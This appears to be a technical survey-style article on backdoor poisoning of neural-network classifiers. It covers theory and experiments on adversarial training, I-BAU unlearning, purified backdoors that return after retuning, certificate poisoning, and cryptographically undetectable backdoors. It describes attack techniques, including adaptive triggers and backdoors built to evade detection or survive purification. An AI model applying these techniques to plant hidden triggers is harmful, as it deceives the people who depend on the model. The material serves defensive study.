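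A backdoor attacker can produce sets of inputs by applying an allowed trigger to inputs from outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for these sets is at least 1, and that no attack meets their definition of success if it is 0. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once.

The simplest vulnerable case is a linear classifier whose inputs have $d$ features when ordinary data lies in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions. The capacity is then at least $d-s$, and a vector perpendicular to the subspace works as a trigger. An attacker who doesn't know the subspace can use a random direction, which works with probability $1-\delta$ when $d$ is at least of order $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from the true decision boundary to the nearest data.

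If ordinary data instead fills a convex region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have zero capacity, because changing such a classifier to mislabel triggered inputs would also make it mislabel some ordinary data.

Data that covers the whole input space doesn't always prevent the attack, though. Suppose the data covers the interval from 0 to 1, the true label switches $s$ times along it, and the learner's classifier can switch up to $d$ times. Two extra switches can flip the label at a single point, where ordinary data falls with probability zero. The capacity is therefore at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

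### Why the attacker needs a number and not a share

When the capacity is at least 1, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{adv}}$$

for an attack success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon_{adv}$, with probability $1-\delta$. The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal H)$, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula.

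The two-feature example shows why. The second feature is 0 in ordinary inputs, so its weight never affects their scores, and adding a million more of them would not constrain it. Only the poisoned examples determine the weight. There must be enough of them for the learner to generalise to other triggered inputs, as with any pattern in the data. If 500 are enough, they make up 1% of a dataset of 50,000 and 0.01% of a dataset of five million.

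This argument requires a learner that fits every example, whatever it takes. Manoj and Blum also consider a more cautious linear learner with weights $w$, which requires a score of at least 1 in the right direction for every example and keeps $\|w\|\le 1/\gamma$. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, a learner that met these requirements would have to score some input $x$ at −1 or below, and the same input with the trigger $\eta$ at +1 or above:

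$$1\ \le\ \langle w,x+\eta\rangle\ \le\ -1+\|w\|\,\|\eta\|\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|w\|\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\|\eta\|}$$

If the trigger is no longer than $\gamma$, fitting the poisoned data requires a $\|w\|$ above the limit. In the two-feature example $\gamma=1$, so the learner may use weights of length up to 1, but a trigger of length 0.3 requires a length of at least 6.7. The learner cannot fit the poisoned data, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

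### When adversarial training detects a backdoor

Adversarial training extends this idea beyond linear classifiers. The defender minimises the adversarial loss, which here is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed trigger. If the minimised loss is low, the defender keeps the classifier; otherwise, the defender rejects the dataset as corrupted. Manoj and Blum prove that, with high probability, the attack fails in both cases.

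The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the training set contains enough poison for the attack to work, and the learner still reaches a very low adversarial loss. With enough data, the loss on new inputs is low too, so the learner rarely assigns the target label to triggered inputs. But the learner has also fitted the poisoned examples, so it nearly always assigns them that label, which is a contradiction.

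The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The defender knows the set of possible triggers, and none of them changes an input's true label.
- The defender can compute the adversarial loss and find the classifier that minimises it.
- The training set is large compared with the VC dimension of the adversarial loss, which must be finite.
- Some available classifier resists every allowed trigger on clean data. Otherwise the loss would be high without any poison.

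Manoj and Blum point out that their result does not automatically cover deep networks, because VC dimension does not explain how well these networks generalise. Finding the minimum of the adversarial loss may also be intractable. The contradiction comes from the false labels, so a clean-label backdoor need not raise the adversarial loss.

### Filtering and robust training

Another way to get a backdoor-free model is to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum show that this problem is nearly equivalent to training a robust classifier, because a solution to either gives a solution to the other.

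Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the training set. If a filter removes enough of it and keeps nearly all the clean examples, adversarial training on the remaining data produces a classifier that resists every allowed trigger.

In the other direction, the defender starts with a training method that tolerates poison, and uses it to build a filter:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
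2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Run each classifier on the half it has not seen, and delete every example on which its answer differs from the label.

A robust classifier gives a triggered image its true label. A poisoned image carries the target label instead, so the defender deletes it because its label disagrees with the classifier's prediction. The proof allows poison to make up at most a sixth of the data and requires a training method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison. This factor of two is one reason the equivalence is only approximate. The two problems are also computationally equally hard, but only when the defender can minimise the adversarial loss efficiently, which is possible for some linear classifiers.

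The equivalence means that robust training does not avoid the difficulty of identifying the poison, since any robust training method that succeeds could also be used to identify it. Some later work combines robust training with identifying the poison. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a 2024 method by Zhao and Wressnegger splits the dataset and trains adversarially, with the aim of producing a model that is free of backdoors and robust to adversarial examples.

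### The experiment on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tried the detection procedure on a small neural network for handwritten digits, a task they chose because adversarial training works reasonably well on it when the data is clean. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel. These are the results with "0" as the target label:

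| Share poisoned | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Adversarial loss in training, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
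| 30% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Adversarial training kept the backdoor success rate at 0.05 or below, compared with 1.00 after ordinary training. In repeat tests with each of the other nine digits as the target, the highest rate was 0.06, for the digit "9" at 30% poison.

Under adversarial training, the training error is close to the share of poisoned examples plus the network's 0.02 error on clean data, as we would expect if the network fitted the clean examples and almost none of the false labels. Ordinary training left a training error of only 0.01 at every level of poison, because the network learned the false labels too.

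The adversarial loss rose with the share of poisoned data, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't reliably reveal small amounts of poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, the loss was 0.13, compared with 0.09 on clean data, and each estimate could be off by about 0.02. A defender without a clean dataset for comparison wouldn't know that 0.13 was high. In this case, missing the poison would not have mattered, because the backdoor had failed anyway.

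The test favoured the defence, however, because the trigger was no larger than the perturbations in training.

### When adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant

By contrast, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) had found experimentally, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, that a network becomes more vulnerable to backdoor attacks as its robustness to adversarial examples increases. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies for the general observation that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may come with greater vulnerability to backdoors.

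To find out when this happens, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the triggers and the perturbations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Two of the attacks used small patches, and two, Blend and WaNet, altered the whole image. They used four kinds of perturbation, including the usual small changes to pixel values and *spatial* perturbations, which move pixels instead of changing their values.

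With the usual per-pixel limit on perturbations, the success rate of a checkerboard patch at first rose as the perturbations grew, as Weng and colleagues' finding would suggest. At a limit of 12/255 of the full pixel range, the patch worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it ignored perturbation size.

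Spatial perturbations reduced the same backdoor's attack success to 3.0% and preserved more clean accuracy, at 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels distorts the patch. But on Blend, spatial training reduced attack success only to about 80%. Training with changes of just 4/255 to pixel values reduced it to 4.6%, with 87.2% clean accuracy. The WaNet attack failed against every kind of perturbation they tried.

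Searching for damaging perturbations was worthwhile. When Gao and colleagues used random distortions instead, which reduced clean accuracy about as much, the checkerboard patch still worked 45% of the time and the Blend attack 57%.

### What explains the conflicting results

Most of the disagreement arises because the perturbations used in training can reproduce or destroy some triggers but not others. Manoj and Blum's "X" trigger was within the perturbation limit. A checkerboard patch replaces pixels and can change them by much more than 12/255, or 0.05 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Training cannot erase such a patch or add it to other images, so the patch remains a reliable sign of the target class.

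This explains why the defence fails, but not why it makes the model more vulnerable. According to the meta-review of Weng and colleagues' paper (NeurIPS, 2020), which also attributes this explanation to the paper, robust models tend to rely on different features from ordinary ones, and so they learn triggers consistent with the class more readily.

If the attacker puts the patch only on images that really belong to the target class, an ordinary model can classify many of them by subtle textures, so it relies less on the patch. Adversarial training discourages reliance on these textures because small perturbations can change them, but the patch remains reliable. The checkerboard attack whose success rose with the perturbation limit used correct labels. Correct labels can't be the full explanation, though. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues gave the patched images false labels, and training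 with small changes to pixel values still failed to stop the attack.

The drop at 16/255 is harder to explain, because perturbations of that size still can't erase the patch. Larger perturbations don't always help, either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched unpoisoned ImageNet models for patterns that act like triggers. The success rate of such a pattern fell to 20% on a model trained with a Euclidean perturbation limit of 1.0, but a search on the model trained with a limit of 3.0 found one that worked 60% of the time.

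### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the right kind of perturbation in advance. Gao and colleagues therefore combined small changes to pixel values with spatial ones. On CIFAR-10, this *composite adversarial training* reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

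The results on CIFAR-100 were worse. Average attack success was 5.5%, but a version of Blend with a random pattern still worked 22.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. Neural Attention Distillation, which needs clean data, kept more accuracy on both datasets (88.2% and 61.8%), but attacks succeeded more often (7.8% and 20.8%).

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They optimised small changes to 1% of the training images so that a model would learn the trigger despite adversarial training. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against training with pixel changes of up to 8/255. This is only weak evidence that the defence is secure. The attacker's optimisation problem is hard to solve, and Gao and colleagues suspect this is why the attack failed. Even against ordinary training, its success rate never exceeded 49%. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness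 of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, makes the narrower claim that training with common perturbations works only for certain trigger patterns.

### A bound for small changes to correctly labelled data

Adversarial training has a firmer theoretical basis against *delusive attacks*, which have no trigger. The attacker slightly changes the training inputs, possibly all of them, and leaves their labels correct, in order to lower the model's accuracy on clean data. If the attacker moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$, then, as Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved, every classifier $f$ satisfies

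$$\mathcal R_{nat}(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{adv}(f,\widehat{\mathcal D})$$

The left side is the expected loss on the clean distribution $\mathcal D$. The right side is the expected loss on the poisoned distribution $\widehat{\mathcal D}$ when an adversary may move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. The inequality holds because each clean input lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version, so the worst-case loss around the poisoned version is at least the loss on the clean input. Adversarial training on the poisoned data reduces the right side, and so lowers this upper bound on the clean loss.

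Tao and colleagues illustrate the effect with one strong feature, which averages 1 in the direction of the label, and many weak ones that average only $\eta$. The attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ so it points away from the label. With $\eta=0.01$ and 20,000 weak features, an ordinary classifier learns a weight of 1 for the strong feature and −0.01 for each weak one. On a typical clean input it scores 1 − 20,000 × 0.01² = −1, so it predicts the wrong label. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=2\eta$ produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and scores +1.

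The bound does not cover false labels. It requires the defender to train with perturbations at least as large as the attacker's, but it may be too loose to be useful if the defender's are much larger. It applies to the loss on clean inputs, so a low value doesn't rule out a backdoor that takes effect only when the attacker adds a trigger.

### An attack on adversarial training itself

The following year, much the same group showed how an attacker could exploit that last gap. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduces the *stability attack*, in which the attacker slightly changes the training data so that adversarial training produces a model that is accurate on clean inputs but not robust at test time.

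The poisoning makes the training examples easier to classify. The attacker shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ *towards* the correct label, so the weak features average $\eta+\varepsilon$. Adversarial training with the usual limit of $\varepsilon$ can only shift them back to $\eta$, so they still appear useful and the classifier relies on them as much as an ordinary classifier would. An adversary can reverse them at test time. With $\varepsilon=2\eta$, little noise and enough weak features, accuracy under attack falls below 1%.

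In this model the defender has to raise the training limit to $\varepsilon+\eta$, just enough to cancel the weak features. Tao and colleagues prove that $2\varepsilon$ suffices for any data distribution. A perturbed test input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean input, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version, so the perturbed and poisoned inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. In practice, they recommend about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$.

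The $2\varepsilon$ result also applies to some backdoors. If the attacker changes each training input by at most $\varepsilon$, keeps the labels correct, and uses a trigger no larger than $\varepsilon$, a low adversarial loss at $2\varepsilon$ on the poisoned distribution implies a low expected loss on triggered inputs. But this holds for the true maximum loss, which a gradient search may miss, so the loss the defender measures may be lower than the loss on triggered inputs.

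## Why adversarial removal gives no guarantee

After adversarial unlearning, a defender might argue that the backdoor is gone because the model resists every perturbation the search can find. In full, the argument is:

1. The search finds no perturbation that fools the model on the clean images.
2. So no perturbation within the size limit fools it on those images.
3. The trigger is a perturbation within the size limit.
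4. The model behaves on new images as it does on the clean ones.
5. So the trigger no longer works.

The defender knows only that the search found no working trigger. Whether the backdoor is gone depends on how thorough the search was, which trigger the attacker chose and how well the clean images represent new ones.

### A search can miss the worst perturbation

Let $H(\delta,\theta)$ again be the model's average loss on the clean images after the defender adds $\delta$ to each of them. If the search returns $\hat\delta$, the defender knows only that

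$$H(\hat\delta,\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta}H(\delta,\theta)$$

The measured loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. An upper bound would limit how many images a trigger could fool the model on. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, because the correct label has a probability of at most one half. So if no allowed perturbation could raise the average loss on the clean images above 0.07, no allowed trigger could fool the model on more than about 10% of them.

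A gradient search can miss a trigger even when the trigger is an allowed perturbation. Suppose the trigger is five white pixels in a corner that is black in ordinary images. One neuron computes $\max(0,\ p_1+\dots+p_5-4)$ from those pixels, and the network adds a large multiple of the result to the target label's score. The neuron's output and gradient are both zero until the five values add up to more than 4, so a search that starts from $\delta=0$, as I-BAU's does, gets no information from this neuron about which pixels to brighten. The trigger's length is $\sqrt5$, far below the limit of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used.

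Backdoors learned from poisoned data probably rarely look like this, or I-BAU would not work as well as it does. But some are harder to remove than others. On CIFAR-10, one round of I-BAU was enough for most attacks with a single target, while removing seven triggers with seven targets took more than 200 rounds. Zeng and colleagues noticed that triggers the attacker had optimised were easier to find. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate doesn't know how many rounds are enough.

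### What the convergence theorem proves

I-BAU's convergence theorem concerns the accuracy of its gradient. After $t$ steps of the inner computation, the error in the implicit hypergradient satisfies

$$\big\|\nabla\tilde\psi(\theta)-\nabla\psi(\theta)\big\|\ \le\ \Big(c_1+c_2\,\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\Big)\rho(t)+c_3\,q^t$$

Here $\rho(t)$ measures how far the search still is from the point it converges to, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the smoothness of the loss and on $C_\delta$. The factor $q<1$ depends on $\kappa$, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, and equals $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ at the best step size. Both terms vanish as $t$ grows, so a longer computation gives a more accurate gradient.

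That can take many steps. If $\kappa=100$, then $q\approx0.98$, and five solver iterations, the number Zeng and colleagues used in practice, still leave 90% of the last term. They also assume that $\rho(t)$ goes to zero, meaning that the search converges. Even an accurate gradient only gives the defender a direction in which to change the parameters. It doesn't guarantee that the changes will lead to a model with no backdoor.

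The theorem also assumes that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. This looks like a slip for strongly *concave*, because the proof needs successive search steps to converge to a single point, and a search that climbs the loss does so when the loss is strongly concave, with a single peak. Even a linear classifier violates strong concavity. Its cross-entropy loss curves upwards in $\delta$, so the maximum lies on the edge of the allowed region, where the gradient is generally not zero and the formula behind the hypergradient no longer holds. A deep network's loss can have many peaks, as well as flat stretches like the one in the five-pixel example, so it satisfies neither version of the assumption.

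### Triggers outside the search

A perfect search would still cover only the perturbations the defender allowed. Zeng and colleagues tested size limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit beyond the range of valid pixel values, on a traffic-sign model with a watermark trigger of length 8.7. I-BAU worked well with the limits that exceeded the trigger's length. Large limits reduced clean accuracy only slightly in this test, so Zeng and colleagues recommend choosing a large one. A larger limit makes the search region more likely to contain the trigger, but also harder to search thoroughly.

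No limit is large enough if the attacker doesn't add a fixed pattern. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image, so no single $\delta$ reproduces the warp's effect on all of them. I-BAU nevertheless cut WaNet's success rate from 99.6% to 10.8%, and that of an attack with a separate trigger for each image from 99.2% to 9.6%. In another test, the attacker replaced the whole image with a picture of Hello Kitty, and attack success fell from 100% to 0%. That test used only one image, so the success rate could only be 0% or 100%.

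The theorems don't explain these good results, and Zeng and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They also lowered I-BAU's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 for WaNet. Without a theorem, we can't tell which other triggers of this kind I-BAU will remove. In the 2023 tests by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, for example, it did poorly against an attack that adapts its trigger to each image.

### From a few clean images to all images

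Two further theorems address whether robustness on the clean images extends to new ones. For a linear classifier with weights of norm at most $C_\theta$ and inputs of norm at most $\chi$, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{error on } x+\delta\big]\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C_\delta)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

The term $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the $n$ clean images that the model gets wrong, or gets right by a margin of at most $\gamma$, when $\delta$ is present.

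At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.05 for 5,000 clean images and 0.37 for 100. The middle term can be much larger. An all-white CIFAR-10 image has a length of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, so with $C_\theta=1$, $C_\delta=10$ and 5,000 images the term can reach 1.85, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Sharing one perturbation across all images does reduce the middle term. The corresponding bound for a separate perturbation of each image multiplies that term by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, and $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

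The theorem for neural networks has a similar form. Apart from constants and a slowly growing logarithm, its main term is

$$\frac{\ln n\,\big(\|X\|+\sqrt n\big)}{\gamma n}\Big(\prod_i s_i\varrho_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (a_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad a_1=a_0\big(1+m_1\sqrt n\,C_\delta\big)$$

where $X$ contains the clean images, $s_i\varrho_i$ limits how much layer $i$ can stretch its input, $a_i$ is another measure of the size of that layer's weights, and $m_1$ is the width of the first layer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee improves with more clean images. But although the fraction on the left shrinks at about the rate $1/\sqrt n$, $a_1$ grows at the rate $\sqrt n$ and cancels the improvement. As they state it, the bound does not fall as the clean dataset grows.

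In experiments, robustness carried over to new images much better than these bounds suggest. After I-BAU, the error on triggered images differed by 1.67 percentage points between the clean dataset and new data when the clean dataset had 500 images, by 0.71 with 2,500 and by 0.35 with 5,000. Those images came from the same source as the training data, as the theorems require. When Wei and colleagues gave other purification methods data from different sources, attack success fell further in some cases and rose in others.

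The error $\hat R_\gamma$ is harder to bound. To rule out an unknown trigger, the defender must show that this error is low for every allowed perturbation, which a search cannot do.

### Backdoors that come back

A purified model can stop responding to the trigger but keep most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by checking how easily purified models relearn their backdoors.

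They planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them with clean labels, by poisoning 5% of the training data. They then purified the models with five methods, including I-BAU, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and FT-SAM. The other two were Feature Shift Tuning, a fine-tuning method that the same group had proposed earlier, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the model on images that carry the reconstruction and their correct labels. Finally, they retuned each purified model for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned. The averages below are over the four attacks:

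| Model | Attack success before retuning | Average after retuning | Range after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9–100% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0–100% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2–100% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6–100% |
| Purification with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4–4.9% |

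The first row is the control, a model that had never had a backdoor. It barely learned one from so few poisoned images, so the purified models must have kept something from their original training. Min and colleagues had to use this few images because ten with the BadNets trigger, instead of five, would have planted a backdoor in the clean model too. They found the same pattern with other networks and datasets, and with a poisoning rate of 10%.

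This result matters most to someone who downloads a purified model and fine-tunes it on new data, since an attacker who slips a few images into that data could restore the backdoor. It doesn't show that a purified model misbehaves if nobody trains it further.

The last row shows that a backdoor can be removed much more thoroughly when the defender knows the exact trigger and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that carry it. BTI-DBF does nearly the same thing with a reconstructed trigger, but this only suppressed the backdoors, and they came back.

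Min and colleagues looked for the reason by mixing the weights of each backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of its purified version, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the purified model at $t=1$ and the backdoored model at $t=0$. For most defences, attack success rose above 20% when $t$ was only a little below one half. After purification with the real trigger, attack success stayed low until $t$ fell below 0.2. The paper concludes that ordinary purification stops too close to the backdoored model, so a little retuning can undo it.

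### A repair that anticipates being undone

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, trains the model to classify correctly even when its weights move part of the way back towards the backdoored ones:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

At each step, the defender moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ towards $W_0$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$. The defender computes this gradient on a mix of clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. Since the backdoor is stronger at the shifted weights, the gradient is larger there and pushes the model further from $W_0$.

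On CIFAR-10, purification left average attack success at 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% afterwards. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success after retuning averaged 7.5% and reached a maximum of 14.3%, and purification lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

Min and colleagues chose $\rho$ separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this. They suggest raising $\rho$ until clean accuracy approaches a chosen minimum, such as 92%, and report that values above 0.3 gave similar results. The method still relies on a reconstructed trigger, so attackers have a reason to look for triggers that are hard to reconstruct.

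### Attacks designed against purification

A benchmark measures how a defence performs against attacks that already exist. I-BAU's success against eleven attacks doesn't establish how likely it is to stop the next one, because the next attacker won't choose at random from those eleven. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this, saying they looked forward to the first attack that could evade I-BAU.

An adaptive attacker can change either the input or the model. Min and colleagues left the purified model's weights alone and added a small perturbation to each triggered image, chosen to imitate the effect of retuning. This raised attack success on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points. The same perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger or on models that had never had a backdoor, so they were not ordinary adversarial examples. Adversarial unlearning searches for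 perturbations around clean images, and this result suggests it can leave weaknesses around triggered ones.

They describe the attack as needing only queries to the purified model, but they constructed the perturbations on a retuned copy of that model, and making such a copy requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights could construct the perturbations on a model purified by a different defence. The average success rate for perturbations transferred between defences in this way was 32.1%, which is much lower but still far above the few per cent that the defences seemed to achieve.

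*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. They tested twelve attacks against seventeen defences and found that attacks with inconspicuous triggers and internal features still left conspicuous traces in the weights, which some defences could exploit. They then built an attack that limits those traces while it plants the backdoor, and it withstood the defences better than all twelve. Their attacker supplies the trained model and so has more control than someone who can only poison data. Still, a defence like Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for unusually sensitive neurons, so it depends on the attacker not having reduced that sensitivity.

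### A robustness certificate for the finished model

The defender can replace the gradient search with a proof about small changes to the test input. The usual method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change to the input of Euclidean length below

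$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, for example, $r$ is 0.32. The proof makes no assumption about how the model was trained or what it contains, so it holds for a backdoored model too. The probabilities are estimates from samples, which leaves a small chance of error that the defender can set in advance.

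Such a certificate rules out every added trigger shorter than $r$ at that input, including triggers that no search has found. But many triggers are longer. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) reports an average radius of about 0.5 for ships in CIFAR-10, in models trained on noisy images. The watermark trigger in Zeng's traffic-sign test had a length of 8.7. A normally trained network had an average radius close to zero, because it classifies noisy images badly. A defender with a finished model may therefore have to retrain it on noisy images before certification is of much use.

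A certificate can also be valid when the backdoor has worked. Suppose a photograph already contains a long trigger when it reaches the model. The smoothed model may classify it as "speed limit" with a radius of 0.3, which means that small changes to the *triggered* photograph don't affect the classification.

Even for an ordinary photograph $x$, the guarantee is weaker than the joint promise that poisoning and trigger together make no difference. If $h(x,\mathcal D')$ is the smoothed prediction after training on the poisoned data, the certificate proves that

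$$h(x+\delta,\ \mathcal D')=h(x,\ \mathcal D')\qquad\text{for all } \|\delta\|<r$$

The joint guarantee requires the prediction to match $h(x,\mathcal D)$, the prediction after training on clean data. A test-time certificate only shows that the prediction matches $h(x,\mathcal D')$, the prediction after training on poisoned data, so the defender would also have to know that $h(x,\mathcal D')=h(x,\mathcal D)$. A model poisoned to classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign could have large certified radii for those wrong predictions.

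### Poisoning the certificate

An attacker can also use poisoning to reduce certified radii. Mehra and colleagues made imperceptible changes to training images from one class and kept their labels correct. They chose the changes to minimise the average certified radius for that class after the victim trained on the data.

For example, suppose two equally large classes of one-dimensional data have means −1 and +1, and the victim fits a linear classifier by least squares. The boundary lies at the overall mean, 0, so a test point at −1 has a certified radius of 1. If the attacker shifts every training example of the negative class 0.5 to the left, the boundary moves to −0.25, and the radius at the same test point falls to 0.75. Mehra and colleagues prove that, when the limit on the changes is small enough, shifting the whole class away from the other is the attacker's best choice in this setting.

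Neural networks were much more vulnerable. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 class "ship" with $\sigma=0.25$:

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

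MACER trains the model to have large certified radii, and SmoothAdv trains it on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Certified accuracy here is the share of ships that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius above zero.

The poisoned model's certificates are still valid, but they are smaller because the decision boundary has actually moved. For the model trained on noisy images, the average change needed to turn a ship into an adversarial example fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A defender who checks certificates on trusted test images would see the damage, but could not tell whether poison or a difficult class caused it.

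The experiment also shows why it matters that an attack takes the defence into account. An earlier kind of poisoning, optimised against ordinary training, cut an ordinary model's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%. Against a model trained on noisy images, it cut accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. Testing only that attack would have suggested that training with noise protects against poisoning.

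### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches and more tests cannot rule out every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect.

Their first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless small changes to the input's values encode a valid signature. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. A search for the trigger would fail for the same reason, even if the defender could read the code and see that it checks signatures.

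The second construction applies to certain simple networks whose first layer is random. The trainer plants the backdoor by choosing that randomness dishonestly, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build backdoored networks that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

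A classifier can therefore be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example. This rules out any efficient test that reliably certifies a network itself as robust. It doesn't contradict randomised smoothing, because those certificates apply to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it.

These results rule out a general proof that a given efficient search will find every backdoor in every model. They concern a trainer who controls the whole process, and don't show that someone who can only corrupt some of the data could plant the same kind of backdoor. The second construction also doesn't cover the deep networks in the purification experiments.

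A defender may not need to find the backdoor, however. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, by using what is known about the true labels. Suppose the correct output is a linear function $f$ with no constant term. Then for any $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

To get the correct output for a suspicious input $x$, the defender can choose $r$ at random and run the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead. The random shift scrambles any trigger in $x$. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, both outputs will probably be correct, and subtracting the output for $r$ from the output for $x+r$ gives the correct output for $x$. Real-valued inputs need more care, because $x+r$ may not look like a typical input.

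Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, cleaning one prediction at a time. A second, more resource-intensive method replaces the whole model with a backdoor-free one. It requires the true labels to be close to a function with a few large Fourier coefficients, meaning a few simple wave-like components capture much of the function's behaviour. Neither method requires access to the model's internals.

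These assumptions are about the true labels, not the model, so the attacker can't invalidate them. But they are hard to justify for photographs. If the class of a street sign were close to a linear or simple polynomial function of its pixels, there would be little reason to use a deep network to recognise it.

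## Differential privacy as a limit on what poisoned examples can do

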